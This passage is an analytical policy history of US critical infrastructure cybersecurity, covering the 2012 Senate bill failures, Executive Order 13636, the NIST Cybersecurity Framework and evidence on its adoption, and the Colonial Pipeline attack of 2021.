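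Baker argued that privacy groups had made information sharing so controversial that Congress could not pass it separately. They had fought CISPA, and in May some of them raised concerns about the February bill in the ACLU's *Coalition Letter to the Senate Expressing Deep Concerns with the S. 2105* (2012). But by July 31 they were defending the July bill's privacy protections against Republican amendments. In October, according to Feinstein, the ACLU's executive director said of the bill's approach to information sharing, "I think it strikes the right balance."

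The groups' concerns still made it harder to bargain for Republican votes. Hutchison wanted companies to be able to send threat information directly to defense agencies. Feinstein said that several senators considered a military-run exchange "a complete non-starter", so a concession to win Hutchison's vote might have lost the sponsors some Democratic votes. General Alexander, who led the NSA and the military's cyber command, had written to Reid in support of a civilian exchange, which gave the military a smaller role than some Republicans wanted.

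Baker thought Obama had "probably contributed as much as Senate Republicans" to the collapse, because the White House had threatened to veto CISPA on "fairly flimsy grounds". The White House objected in part that inspectors general, rather than the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, would review how agencies handled private data. Obama had left that board without members for nearly all of his first term.

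The criticism is fair, and the veto threat helps explain why no information-sharing law passed in 2012. It is a much less convincing explanation for the Senate votes. The White House supported the July bill, but 40 Republicans voted against ending debate on it. Baker believed the threat had soured the atmosphere in the Senate, but none of the four Republican opponents who spoke on November 14 mentioned the threat.

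Baker thought McCain had done the most to rally opposition and then was "unable or unwilling to deliver a compromise". McCain's conduct in November supports that view. He asked for about five amendments and voted no even though Lieberman agreed to them. But neither McCain nor Lieberman could guarantee those amendments. Once the Senate had voted to end debate, a simple majority could have passed the bill, and Republicans would have had to trust Reid to keep a promise that Lieberman had made for him.

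Baker left Reid off his list, although in the bill's last days Republicans complained most about Reid's handling of amendments. They had a case. In the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*, Lieberman defended the bill's long preparation by citing 33 Senate hearings on cybersecurity in that Congress, but he also counted four House committee meetings to amend and approve bills and none in the Senate. Thomas Carper recalled that the Senate had recently considered 50 or 60 amendments to a postal bill, some of them irrelevant, so a more open process was possible.

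If amendments had been the main obstacle, though, Reid's offer in November should have changed at least a few votes. Feinstein also said that Reid had offered in the summer to hold votes on a list of relevant amendments, and that Republicans never supplied a list. Reid's tactics deepened the mistrust and gave opponents a respectable reason to vote no, but they probably were not why he fell eight votes short.

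The election year explains less than Baker expected. When he wrote, he could reasonably hope that senators would find it easier to compromise once the election was over, but the second vote, held after the election, produced almost the same result.

The votes most likely failed because too few Republicans wanted federal security standards, even voluntary ones, and the Chamber made it easier for them to refuse. The sponsors' best chance was a deal with Kyl, Graham and Blunt. But the Chamber had attacked that group's draft in June, so the three senators would have had to defy the Chamber to support a compromise based on their own ideas.

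By November, opponents also knew that defeating the bill would not end the matter. A draft executive order was already circulating, and Lieberman told the Senate that he had urged Obama to issue it if Congress failed to act.

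## The executive order of February 2013

Rockefeller asked Obama for an executive order in August 2012, soon after the first failed vote. John Brennan, the president's chief counterterrorism adviser, replied that Obama was determined to use all his existing authority to protect the country from cyberattacks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Both Rockefeller and the White House thought the country would still need legislation. After the second vote, Reid also invited Obama to act alone. "Everyone should understand cybersecurity is dead for this Congress," he said, according to Insurance Journal. He complained that no change to the bill would ever be enough for the Chamber.

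The administration had good reason to prefer a statute to an executive order. On August 1, the day before the first vote, its cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, wrote in a post for the White House that infrastructure needed minimum security standards as well as information sharing. He thought making such standards work would take "incentives only available through legislation".

Officials drafted the order with advice from federal agencies and companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014). Eggerton's *Rockefeller Polls Fortune 500 on Cybersecurity Act* reported as early as September 2012 that Obama might try to "mandate" guidelines from the failed bill. Obama could not impose them on companies that no agency already regulated, but such reports probably did not reassure the bill's opponents. A law firm's note on Mondaq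 described months of speculation and leaks before the order came out.

The White House tried to win over business while it was drafting the order. Daniel wrote in February that over the previous six months it had hosted more than 30 organizations from all 18 infrastructure sectors, heard directly from more than 200 companies, and met trade associations representing another 6,000. If his six months are exact, these talks began less than two weeks after the first vote, while the bill's sponsors still hoped to win the second. He also pointed out that the order reflected recommendations from a House Republican task force.

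Reactions were mostly optimistic, but the Congressional Research Service recorded three objections. Some critics thought the order added little to what the government already did. Others feared that it would make Congress less likely to pass a bill, or that agencies would use their existing powers to regulate more. The Chamber had similarly argued that the July bill's voluntary program was a "springboard" to regulation.

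The second objection is hard to test. The few cybersecurity bills Congress had passed by mid-December 2014 dealt with the government's own systems, its workforce and information sharing at DHS. That fits the critics' prediction, but the Senate had already failed twice to pass a broader bill before there was an order to reduce the pressure on Congress.

Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on February 12, 2013. He issued a companion directive the same day, the White House's *Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2013), which officials embargoed until he had delivered his State of the Union address.

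### Warnings for companies and a framework from NIST

Section 4 of *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave the Attorney General, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to issue instructions for producing unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific targets. If intelligence officers learned that a foreign group was planning to break into a pipeline company's computers, for example, the government was supposed to warn that company quickly. Companies with the right clearances could also receive classified reports.

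The order opened DHS's Enhanced Cybersecurity Services program to every infrastructure sector. The program, which had grown out of the Pentagon's pilot for defense contractors, gave classified threat data to eligible companies or to commercial security providers that protected them. The order also required DHS to speed up security clearances for infrastructure companies' staff and to bring more private experts into government temporarily to advise on what information would be useful to infrastructure owners.

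All of this improved the flow of information from the government to companies, but, as the note on Mondaq pointed out, the order did not expand companies' ability to share their own information with the government. A pipeline company that wanted to warn DHS or a competitor still had to consider the same privacy and antitrust laws. Obama could promise companies only that the information they volunteered would get the protection from disclosure that Congress had created in 2002.

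Section 5 was meant to reassure the privacy groups. It required agencies to build privacy protections into everything they did under the order, and DHS's privacy and civil liberties officers had to publish an assessment of the risks within a year. Because the order did not override any privacy law, those groups had much less to oppose in it than in CISPA.

Section 7 required NIST to lead the writing of a "Cybersecurity Framework", a set of standards and procedures to help owners manage cyber risk. NIST had to use industry's existing standards and best practices as far as possible, hold an open public review, and avoid favoring particular technologies. It had 240 days to publish a preliminary version and a year to publish the final one, which it released on the deadline, February 12, 2014.

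This was close to what Rockefeller had suggested to the Senate in July 2012. But the July bill would have let a council of agencies amend or add to industry's proposals sector by sector, while the order called for one framework across all sectors. DHS could set performance goals for the Framework, but neither DHS nor NIST could require a private company to use it.

Section 8 created a voluntary program to encourage use of the Cybersecurity Framework. The agency responsible for each sector could write extra guidance with the sector coordinating council. The Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury had 120 days to recommend incentives and say which would need legislation. The Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, studied whether to put security standards into federal contracts. Contracts gave the president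 more influence than most of the order did, because the government can set terms for its suppliers. But a water utility sells mainly to its city, so federal contract terms would rarely apply to it.

### The confidential list

Section 9 gave DHS 150 days to list the infrastructure where a cyberattack or similar event "could reasonably result in" a catastrophe for a region or the whole country, whether it harmed people's health and safety, the economy or national security. The February bill used the same phrase, but the rest of the order's test was looser. DHS did not have to show that an attack might cause mass deaths or evacuations, and regional harm was enough. The order still barred DHS from listing commercial information technology products, and it also excluded consumer technology services.

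DHS had to tell owners confidentially that they were on the list and explain why. Owners could ask DHS to reconsider, but the order gave them no right to sue. Few would have wanted to sue, because being listed imposed no duties. A listed company's staff got priority for security clearances, and officials reported to the president each year on how much listed owners were participating in the voluntary program.

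Keeping the list secret kept attackers from learning which targets the government thought would do the most damage if attacked. It also kept customers and investors from asking a company on the list what it was doing about its security. The February 2012 bill would have had the same weakness, but it would at least have required the companies to meet a standard.

According to DHS's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk ("Section 9 Report") Summary* (2018), written under an order from President Donald Trump, the department was still updating the list every year.

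### The companion directive

Presidential Policy Directive 21 assigned federal agencies responsibility for each infrastructure sector. It replaced a Bush directive of December 2003 and reduced the number of sectors from 18 to 16. DHS would coordinate the effort and lead or jointly lead ten sectors. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) remained responsible for water, the Energy Department for energy, and the Treasury for finance.

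The directive covered storms, accidents and physical attacks as well as hacking. It called for two linked national centers at DHS, one for physical infrastructure and one for computer systems. DHS had 150 days to evaluate the partnership with industry and recommend improvements. Within 240 days, it had to demonstrate a way to track threats and failures across the country in nearly real time and produce a successor to the National Infrastructure Protection Plan.

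McCain had wanted a larger role for the NSA and the military. The directive instead confirmed DHS's central role, though intelligence agencies would supply assessments and the Defense Department would lead work with its own contractors. Like the order, it left every agency's legal powers unchanged.

### What only Congress could have given

The order covered most of the same subjects as Title I of the July bill, but usually in a weaker form.

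| Subject | July bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Government warnings to companies | Procedures for informing all owners, with faster information for certified ones | Sec. 4: warnings to targeted companies and classified data for eligible ones |
| Companies' own threat information | Legal protection for companies that share it | No new protection |
| Security practices | A council of agencies adopts practices for each sector, starting from industry's proposals | Sec. 7: NIST leads the writing of one framework for all sectors, using existing standards |
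| Rewards for joining | A certificate that brings protection from punitive damages and other benefits | Sec. 8: a voluntary program, with a study of possible incentives |
| Most critical infrastructure | The council identifies categories and notifies Congress | Sec. 9: DHS keeps a list and notifies owners confidentially |
| Existing regulators | They may make the practices mandatory and must explain to Congress if they do not | Sec. 10: executive agencies review their rules and propose action if these are insufficient |
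| Incident reports | Owners must report significant incidents | No new duty |

The order's most important omission was liability protection. Only Congress could shield certified owners from punitive damages in state and federal courts, or protect companies from lawsuits over the threat information they shared. Obama could have told an agency to issue certificates, but they would not have limited the damages a jury could award.

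President Obama also could not make private owners report attacks. Unless an existing rule required a report, the government would learn about an intrusion only if it detected the intrusion itself or the company volunteered the information. The order's system of warnings therefore depended partly on voluntary reports from companies.

Section 12 stated that the order gave no agency any regulatory authority beyond what it had "under existing law". Sectors without a regulator would stay that way unless Congress acted. On this point the order fell further short of the February bill than of the July bill, because the sponsors had already dropped new regulatory authority in July. But the July bill would have required annual reports on whether regulators needed more power, which would have kept the question before Congress.

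The order let DHS privately add Harrow Water's pumping station to the list, speed up security clearances for Harrow's staff and warn Harrow of a planned attack. Harrow still had no federal duty to secure the pumps or report an intrusion, and following the Framework would give it no statutory protection from the $200 million in punitive damages in the earlier lawsuit.

### What the regulators concluded

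Opponents of regulation worried most about Section 10. It required agencies that regulated infrastructure security to compare their rules with the preliminary Framework and decide whether those rules were sufficient. They also had to tell the president whether they had clear authority to set requirements based on the Framework, and what further authority they needed. If their rules fell short, they had 90 days from the publication of the final Framework to propose action.

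This was milder than section 103(g) of the July bill, but it could still have led to new rules. Daniel said that regulations might be needed as a "backstop" for gaps in the security of water systems, the power grid and other infrastructure, according to the Benton Institute's *Obama cybersecurity chief warns further regulations may be required*. AMWA, an association of large water utilities, told its members that the EPA would review its power to set "non-voluntary" requirements.

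The review was narrow. Presidents have less control over independent regulatory agencies than over executive departments, so the order only "encouraged" agencies such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to take part. Daniel had named the Treasury and Energy Departments among the regulators that would review their rules, but in May 2014 he announced that only the EPA, the Department of Health and Human Services and DHS were required to report. Their reports covered water, health, transportation and chemicals.

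He also announced the result: existing requirements, "when complemented with strong voluntary partnerships", could deal with the risks. The individual reports took different routes to it:

- **Water.** The EPA found its current requirements sufficient and chose to manage cyber risk through a voluntary partnership.
- **Ports and shipping.** The U.S. Coast Guard reported that it had no clear authority to "regulate" cybersecurity specifically. It did have clear authority over maritime security in general under laws of 2002 and 2006.
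- **Chemicals.** In DHS's *Section 10(b) Report* on chemical plants, officials planned a fact sheet encouraging high-risk plants to consider the parts of the Framework that their existing rules did not cover.
- **Other transportation.** The Transportation Security Administration reported on its approach to "voluntary industry adoption" of the Framework, according to the list of reports in CISA's *EO 13636 Improving CI Cybersecurity*.

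The finding on water is hard to accept, because federal law still did not require water systems to reach any particular level of security. If the EPA's existing requirements were sufficient, it was only because the agency expected utilities to go well beyond them. Nobody could yet know whether utilities would, since the final Framework was just over three months old when Daniel announced the result.

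Daniel also acknowledged that some of the agencies had no clear authority to regulate cybersecurity. The order had asked them to identify any additional authority they needed, so the administration could have gone on to ask Congress for it. Instead, it chose to keep its voluntary approach. After the votes of 2012, it had little reason to expect Congress to grant new regulatory powers, but that political obstacle doesn't show that the existing rules were good enough.

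For the moment, the outcome also weakened the critics' warning about regulation. In April 2014, *Why the Cybersecurity Framework Will Make Us Less Secure* (Dourado and Castillo, 2014) had called the new standards "initially voluntary" and argued that private networks already policed themselves better than the government could. Its best example was McColo, a web-hosting company that served criminal gangs. When McColo's misconduct became public in 2008, the companies that connected it to the internet cut it off, partly to avoid losing their own connections to other networks.

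That is good evidence that networks will punish a member that harms them. It is less relevant to a utility with poorly protected pumps or generators, because such a utility mainly endangers its own customers and their neighbors. Other networks have little reason to disconnect it before an attack. A month after Dourado and Castillo published their paper, the administration decided against new requirements, though the agencies kept whatever powers they had and could use them later.

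Microsoft's *White House highlights value of partnership in cybersecurity regulation* (2014) presented NIST's process as a template for cooperation between government and industry. Scott Charney, a Microsoft executive who held that view, had told the Senate in 2012 that the market could not be expected to meet national security threats. The two positions are compatible, but the Framework did not solve the problem he had described, because it left each owner to decide how much security to pay for.

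### What became of the incentives

In August 2013 the White House published the three departments' reports on incentives, which recommended work in eight areas. Daniel gave an update in February 2015 in the White House's *Strengthening Cyber Risk Management* (2015).

| Incentive | Idea in August 2013 | Position in February 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Work with insurers so that premiums reflect risk | Not mentioned |
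| Grants | Make use of the Framework a condition or a factor in awarding infrastructure grants | The Federal Emergency Management Agency had added the Framework to its grant guidance |
| Faster government services | Give participants some priority for technical help outside emergencies | General support, but no specific program |
| Liability limits | Gather evidence on whether legislation would help | Not mentioned |
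| Simpler regulation | Remove overlapping rules and reduce audits | A report on burdensome rules due by February 2016 |
| Public recognition | Explore optional recognition for participants | Rejected |
| Higher utility rates | Discuss letting utilities recover security costs from customers | The Energy Department was talking to state and local regulators |
| Research | Fund work where no commercial product existed | DHS would publish research priorities that spring |

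The administration rejected public recognition after hearing from infrastructure companies. Daniel explained that a government "seal of approval" would probably make companies use the Framework less flexibly. The concern was reasonable because a seal needs fixed criteria, and companies might have done only enough to earn it. But a seal was the closest thing to certification that the president could offer without Congress.

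Letting utilities recover their costs was the most promising idea. The utility in the first example would not buy a $2 million safeguard worth only $400,000 a year to it. If its regulator let it collect the other $1.6 million from customers, the utility would break even, and the people who benefited from the safeguard would pay for most of it. But state and local regulators usually set utility rates, so the Energy Department could only try to persuade them.

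The other measures were weaker. The grant guidance, for instance, was meant to raise awareness of the Framework and encourage recipients to use its principles. The agencies had originally suggested making use of the Framework a condition of some grants.

By 2015 Daniel believed that "the market offers the most effective incentives" for good security. He cited companies that had told the White House it was in their own and their shareholders' interest to protect their information. Ridge had made the same argument for the Chamber three years earlier, and it still left out the losses of others who depended on those companies. Daniel accepted that the government must step in where private incentives were insufficient, but he proposed no test for deciding when they were.

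## The voluntary framework and its measured effect, 2013 to 2020

NIST had a year to write the Framework but could not require anyone to use it. Whether the market was offering enough would depend largely on what companies did with the Framework.

### Written with industry in a year

NIST started from what companies were already doing, asking them in February 2013 which standards they followed. Between April and November it held five workshops around the country, then arranged the guidance that participants cited most often under common headings. It published a draft at the end of October, according to Power Magazine, took comments for 45 days, and released the final version on time. Lever (2014) reported for the news agency AFP that Obama called it "a great example" of what the private sector could do with the government.

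Baker had allowed two years for DHS to set performance requirements in a single sector. NIST was faster partly because it collected existing standards instead of writing new ones, and partly because companies had little reason to fight over a voluntary document. The only hint of compulsion was that NIST's announcement named regulators, along with companies and their customers, as likely users.

### From function to practice

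The main part of NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2014) is the Core, a catalog of security outcomes grouped into five functions. A company works on all five at once.

| Function | What it covers | Example at Harrow Water |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Knowing the company's systems and risks | List every pump controller and every outside connection |
| Protect | Safeguards that keep the service running | Restrict the contractor's remote connection |
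| Detect | Noticing an intrusion | Flag a login at three in the morning |
| Respond | Containing the damage | Cut the connection and warn the hospitals |
| Recover | Restoring the service | Repair the pumps and revise the plan |

Each function has several categories, 22 in all, and each category contains more specific outcomes called subcategories. NIST listed sections of existing standards beside each subcategory to illustrate one way to achieve it.

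Harrow could use the Core to deal with its contractor's remote connection. The Protect function includes a category called Access Control, which covers limiting access to authorized people and devices. One of its subcategories reads, in full, "Remote access is managed." NIST's references for it include an international standard for industrial control systems and three entries in NIST's catalog of security controls. One of those entries, AC-17, calls for an organization to document the kinds of remote access it allows, set conditions for each, and authorize a connection before anyone uses it. Harrow might therefore send the contractor through a single gateway, require a one-time code as well as a password, open the gateway only during scheduled work, and record every session.

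Another utility might decide that it "manages" remote access because it keeps a list of who has the password. A related subcategory on remote maintenance is firmer, since it says the company should approve and log the work and prevent unauthorized access. But a company could leave out either subcategory, because NIST intended the Core as a set of outcomes to choose from.

A company chooses from the Core by writing two profiles. Its current profile lists the outcomes it already achieves, and its target profile lists the ones it wants. The company then compares the two, ranks the gaps, and plans how to close those that matter most to it. NIST provided no template for either profile.

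The Framework also has four tiers, which describe how a company manages cyber risk. At tier 1 (Partial), the company deals with problems as they come up. At tier 2 (Risk Informed), managers have approved its practices but may not have applied them across the company. At tier 3 (Repeatable), it has formal policies that it updates regularly. At tier 4 (Adaptive), it also learns from past incidents and early warning signs, and shares information with partners before an attack. NIST cautioned that the tiers were not maturity levels, and encouraged companies to move up only when that would reduce risk and "be cost effective".

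NIST left each company to judge what was cost-effective. If the utility in the first example followed NIST's steps faithfully, it would find the weakness, weigh the costs against the benefits, and leave the $2 million safeguard out of its plan. Under one subcategory, a company should consider "its role in critical infrastructure" when deciding how much risk to accept. This gives the utility a reason to think about its neighbors but no money to protect them. The owner chooses both the result and the means under the Framework, whereas the February bill would have had the government set the result.

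NIST revised the Framework in April 2018 after another consultation, which included 105 written responses and a workshop of about 800 people. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, added a sixth function, Govern, and addressed organizations of every kind, not only infrastructure owners.

### The laws that business supported

While NIST was still drafting the framework, Rockefeller introduced another cybersecurity bill, this time with John Thune of South Dakota, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee. The bill authorized NIST to keep working with industry on voluntary guidelines, and otherwise dealt with research, training and public awareness.

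The Chamber supported the bill. On July 29, 2013, a year after the Chamber had warned senators about its scorecard, Josten (2013), its executive vice president for government affairs, wrote to praise the bill's "very sensible and nonregulatory provisions". He also thanked the two senators for moving it "through regular order", the committee process that McCain had accused the sponsors of the 2012 bill of skipping. He was glad that the new bill did not write the administration's Framework process into law, because the Chamber wanted to see how that process turned out first.

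Congress passed the bill in December 2014 as the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act. The act gave NIST's work on the Framework, then ten months old, a basis in statute, so a future president could not end that work just by revoking Obama's order. According to a later edition of the Framework, NIST had to identify a "prioritized, flexible, repeatable, performance-based, and cost-effective approach" that owners could adopt voluntarily. The act gave no agency any regulatory authority, and it barred regulators from using information that companies gave NIST for this work to regulate those companies. It also required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to review the Framework in a series of reports.

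In his letter, Josten had asked for protection from lawsuits for companies that shared threat information. In July 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 12 to 3 for a bill to provide it. Its sponsors, Feinstein and Chambliss, had been on opposite sides in 2012. The Chamber urged the Senate to pass the bill "expeditiously", according to Benton's *Chamber backs Senate cyber bill*. The full Senate never voted on it, but passed a successor by 74 votes to 21 in October 2015. Congress put the final version, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, into a large spending bill, which Obama signed that December.

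The 2015 act lets companies share signs of an attack, such as malicious internet addresses, with one another and the government, even where another law might have stopped them. It protects companies that follow its procedures from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to a threat. DHS runs the main channel to the government, which settled the old argument over civilian or military control mostly in favor of civilian control. But DHS automatically passes the data to other agencies, including the Defense Department, and the government may use it to prosecute certain crimes, such as identity theft and espionage. Many privacy groups opposed the act. Congress set it to expire in September 2025, which led to a lapse.

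Under this law, Harrow could tell DHS and neighboring utilities that someone had stolen its contractor's login, without worrying that its customers would sue it for sharing the details. It could also say nothing, since the law required no one to share.

Congress had now passed information-sharing legislation first, as Rosenzweig recommended in 2012. Companies had the legal protection they wanted for sharing and had accepted no standards in return. Evidence about the voluntary approach became more important because legislators had given up one of the few things they could offer business in a future bargain.

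### Counting the users

NIST had counted more than half a million downloads of the Framework by February 2019, according to GAO. It had been translated into Arabic, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, and many foreign governments had adopted it. This was a notable success for a technical document that no private company had to read, and an American statute could not have produced the foreign adoption. However, the download count measures only interest in the Framework and does not show how many organizations used it.

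Estimates of actual use were rougher. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 percent of American organizations used the Framework in 2015 and forecast that 50 percent would by 2020. People often quoted the forecast, but neither figure showed how thoroughly those organizations used the Framework or whether they operated critical infrastructure.

Surveys were also weak evidence because, as officials at the Department of Transportation pointed out to GAO, the companies that choose to answer do not represent their sector. Suppose that 300 of a sector's 1,000 companies use the Framework. If 40 percent of the users answer a survey but only 10 percent of the nonusers do, the agency hears from 120 users and 70 nonusers. It would conclude that 63 percent of the sector had adopted the Framework, when the true figure is 30 percent.

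In December 2015, GAO found that DHS was promoting the Framework but had no way to measure whether the promotion worked. DHS later acted on that criticism. By February 2018, 12 of the 16 sectors had reviewed the Framework and written any guidance they thought necessary, but GAO found that none of the nine lead agencies had measured how many companies in their sectors used it.

Two years later, two of the nine agencies could track adoption. One was the Defense Department, whose contractors had to follow NIST security requirements that overlapped with the Framework. The other was the General Services Administration, which worked with DHS on government facilities. That sector consisted of public bodies, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies in 2017 to use the Framework and report on it. Both agencies could do so because the government had made the Framework, or something close to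 it, compulsory.

Two more agencies, DHS and the Department of Transportation, had started work. DHS had surveyed small and midsized information technology companies in October 2019 but had not yet reported the results, and Transportation was preparing a survey of its own sector. The other five had not started. Treasury officials told GAO that they could not survey all 800,000 organizations in the financial sector. That is a weak excuse, since a random sample of a thousand would be enough if most of them replied. The harder problem was getting replies. The EPA reported that water utilities had been uneasy about sharing sensitive information and about having their practices scored. Officials at the Energy Department and the Department of Health and Human Services said the obstacle was that the program was voluntary. According to GAO, the count had risen only to three of 16 sectors by 2022,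 and the lead agencies for nine had not even started.

For its 2020 review, GAO also asked industry groups for the names of organizations that used the Framework and interviewed 12 drawn at random from those lists, so its sample excluded nonusers. Six used the whole Framework and six used part of it. Two of the partial users counted themselves as such because they followed ISO 27001, an international standard with some of the same content. GAO wrote on its website that all 12 used the Framework and had seen benefits. None was a water utility, because GAO had limited the interviews to six other sectors.

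Of the twelve organizations, four reported great improvement, six some improvement and two little. GAO defined "some" to mean that the organization had benefited but could have achieved the same results without the Framework. So only a third of these known users credited the Framework with results they would not have achieved otherwise. One of the four said that the Framework's shared vocabulary had made it easier to discuss security budgets inside the company, and that the budgets had gone up. The Framework seems to have helped there with a problem Collins had raised in 2012, that technical staff could not get their chief executives to listen. One of the two that saw little improvement already had a robust program based on international standards.

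### Why adoption does not measure security

Suppose Harrow adopts the Framework. It writes both profiles, includes remote access in its target profile and installs the gateway, but nobody closes a former contractor's old account. A survey would count Harrow as a user, even though an intruder with the old password could still reach the pumps. Intruders entered Colonial Pipeline's network in 2021 through a similar unused account. A neighboring utility that has never read the Framework may be safer than Harrow if it keeps its pumps off every outside network, but the survey would count it as a nonuser.

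Counting specific safeguards is a better way to measure changes in practice than counting users. GAO reported in 2022 that the EPA had done this at 146 water utilities and found a 32 percent increase in their use of recommended controls. This is some of the best evidence that practice changed. But the country has about 50,000 community water systems, and the size of the improvement depends on how many controls the utilities already used. If they had 25 of every 100 recommended controls in place, a 32 percent increase would bring them to 33.

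Counting attacks would be better still, but serious ones are rare. If the Framework cut a company's yearly chance of a successful attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, 100 users would suffer an average of one successful attack a year, and 100 nonusers would suffer two. But by chance, the users would suffer at least as many attacks as the nonusers in about two years out of five. An analyst would need many years of complete records, or thousands of companies, to detect even so large an effect.

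Even a clear difference between companies that adopted the Framework and those that did not might have another cause. A company with a capable security staff is more likely to adopt the Framework and would probably suffer fewer successful attacks anyway. Energy Department officials told GAO that companies in their sector took part in many security programs at once, so nobody could trace an improvement to any one program.

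Better evidence would have to come from outside experts testing companies' defenses or from complete incident reports. The July bill would have provided for incident reports and some inspections, but the executive order provided for neither. The government therefore lacked much of the information it needed to judge whether the voluntary approach was working. GAO warned in 2020 that until agencies collected and reported results, the progress of all 16 sectors would remain "largely unknown".

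### What made partnerships work

Atkins and Lawson (2021), two political scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based *An Improvised Patchwork* on public documents and interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior managers. They found that cooperation between government and infrastructure owners had worked much better in some sectors than in others. The main predictors of success were the nature of the cyber threat to companies' operations and the regulatory pressure on those companies.

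The first predictor fits the economic argument, since a company has the most reason to prepare for an attack that would stop its own business. The second counts against the Chamber's argument that regulation would turn a working partnership into an adversarial one. If that usually happened, the partnerships under the most pressure should have been among the worst.

Atkins and Lawson's findings also supported part of the Chamber's case. They concluded that cooperation depended on trust, which officials and managers often built through personal relationships, and that policy should suit each sector's size and competitive conditions. Lead agencies did better when they knew their industry, understood cybersecurity and had resources to offer. Pressure and cooperation seem to have worked in combination, which neither side had emphasized in 2012.

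This is stronger evidence than a survey of adoption because it explains differences between sectors. But it depends on the judgment of people who had often helped to run the partnerships, and there are too few sectors to separate the causes. Banks, for example, have strict regulators, but they also face constant attacks and can afford large security teams. The study gives good reason to doubt that voluntary cooperation is enough in every sector, though it cannot show how much safer a particular rule would make a given water system.

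Finance was the sector people most often held up as a model. A separate study by Atkins and Lawson, *Cooperation amidst competition* (2021), found that "considerable gaps remain" there too.

### The case for the Framework

Defenders of the Framework could fairly reply that regulated companies also suffered large breaches. In 2015 the health insurer Anthem disclosed that intruders had reached the records of nearly 79 million people, although federal rules required insurers to protect such records. In 2019 an intruder took data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One, a bank under close federal supervision.

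These cases show that rules do not guarantee security, but the rules may still have prevented some breaches, since nobody knows how many more there would have been without them. Banks and insurers also hold data that criminals can sell, and they have to disclose many of their breaches, whereas a water utility with no such duty could suffer an intrusion that the public never heard about. The rules for finance and health were mainly meant to protect records, so they reveal little about what a rule for pumps or pipelines would do.

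Flexibility is a better argument for the voluntary approach, since a single federal standard might have fitted some industries badly. By 2020, according to GAO, 13 of the 16 sectors had guidance that connected the Framework to the tools and standards their companies already used. The American Water Works Association published guidance for water systems two months after the Framework came out and revised it in 2019. The financial sector matched the Framework's Core to its existing regulations, which helped banks organize their work for several regulators under one set of headings.

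The Framework was also useful to people who wanted regulation, because agencies could now write rules and contracts in terms that companies and auditors already knew. The Chamber had feared this in 2012. But the 2017 order applied only to federal agencies, and the Framework was still voluntary for most private infrastructure at the end of the decade.

### The Solarium Commission's verdict

In a 2018 defense law named after McCain, Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to recommend a national strategy. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, led it. The commission conducted more than 300 interviews and had outside teams test its ideas.

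The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) opened with a short story about a hacked and flooded Washington, in which a Senate aide drafts a cybersecurity bill too late. In their introductory letter, King and Gallagher wrote that every commissioner had recognized that "the status quo is not getting the job done". The commissioners were well-informed people from both parties, and their judgment shows that six years of the Framework had not satisfied them, though it does not measure the Framework's effect.

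King and Gallagher were still wary of mandates. They wanted senior executives to "take cyber seriously" without burdening companies with "onerous and counterproductive regulations". The Cyberspace Solarium Commission made more than 75 recommendations, including a national cyber director in the White House, a security certification for cloud services, and updated rules on what companies must report about their security. It also wanted more money and clearer powers for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress had created within DHS in 2018.

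The commission went further for the most important companies, proposing that Congress define a class of "systemically important critical infrastructure" whose owners would get special help from the government and accept additional security requirements in return. This proposal combined the duties of the February bill with the kind of benefits that the July bill had offered. The commission also called for a national law on reporting cyber incidents.

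In *Integration of Effort*, Atkins and Lawson (2021) found these recommendations valuable but insufficient. They wanted the government to work much more closely with a relatively small number of systemically important companies, on terms suited to each sector. Like the February bill, both plans focused on the few owners whose failure would do the most harm to everyone else.

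## The partial return of mandates, 2021 to 2026

On May 7, 2021, a ransom demand reached a control room at Colonial Pipeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Criminals had infected the company's business computers with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Colonial had no sign that they had reached the computers that controlled the flow of fuel, but managers shut the pipeline down as a precaution. The pipeline normally supplied nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chair Cantwell On Cyber Threats to Energy Infrastructure*. The shutdown lasted five days, and drivers across the Southeast emptied filling stations. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, roughly half of which the FBI later recovered.

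The attackers had used a stolen password for an old account that nobody had closed. Closing it would have cost Colonial almost nothing, so the lapse was closer to the corporate inattention Collins had described in 2012 than to a rational decision against an expensive safeguard. Much of the harm still fell on drivers and businesses that had no say in Colonial's security.

### The guidelines Colonial could ignore

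The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had overseen pipeline security since 2001. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that TSA wrote its guidelines in close partnership with the industry and that companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. TSA also offered to review companies' security, but it had no detailed cybersecurity review for pipelines until December 2018. In 2020 it asked Colonial to take part in one.

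Colonial put the review off. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told a House committee that the pandemic and a move to a new building had caused the delay, according to CyberScoop. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat, replied that "delaying these assessments for so long amounts to declining them". She had information that Colonial had turned down even a virtual review. The review was meant to look for weaknesses like the forgotten account, though nobody can know whether reviewers would have found it.

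In fiscal year 2018, TSA completed 23 broader reviews of pipeline companies' security and found 80 percent of the companies in compliance with the voluntary standards. After the Colonial attack, Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, cited that figure as a reason to consider making the standards mandatory. The rate is respectable for guidelines without penalties, but four or five of the 23 companies fell short, and an attack on one company had just disrupted fuel supplies along much of the coast.

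### Binding rules in twenty days

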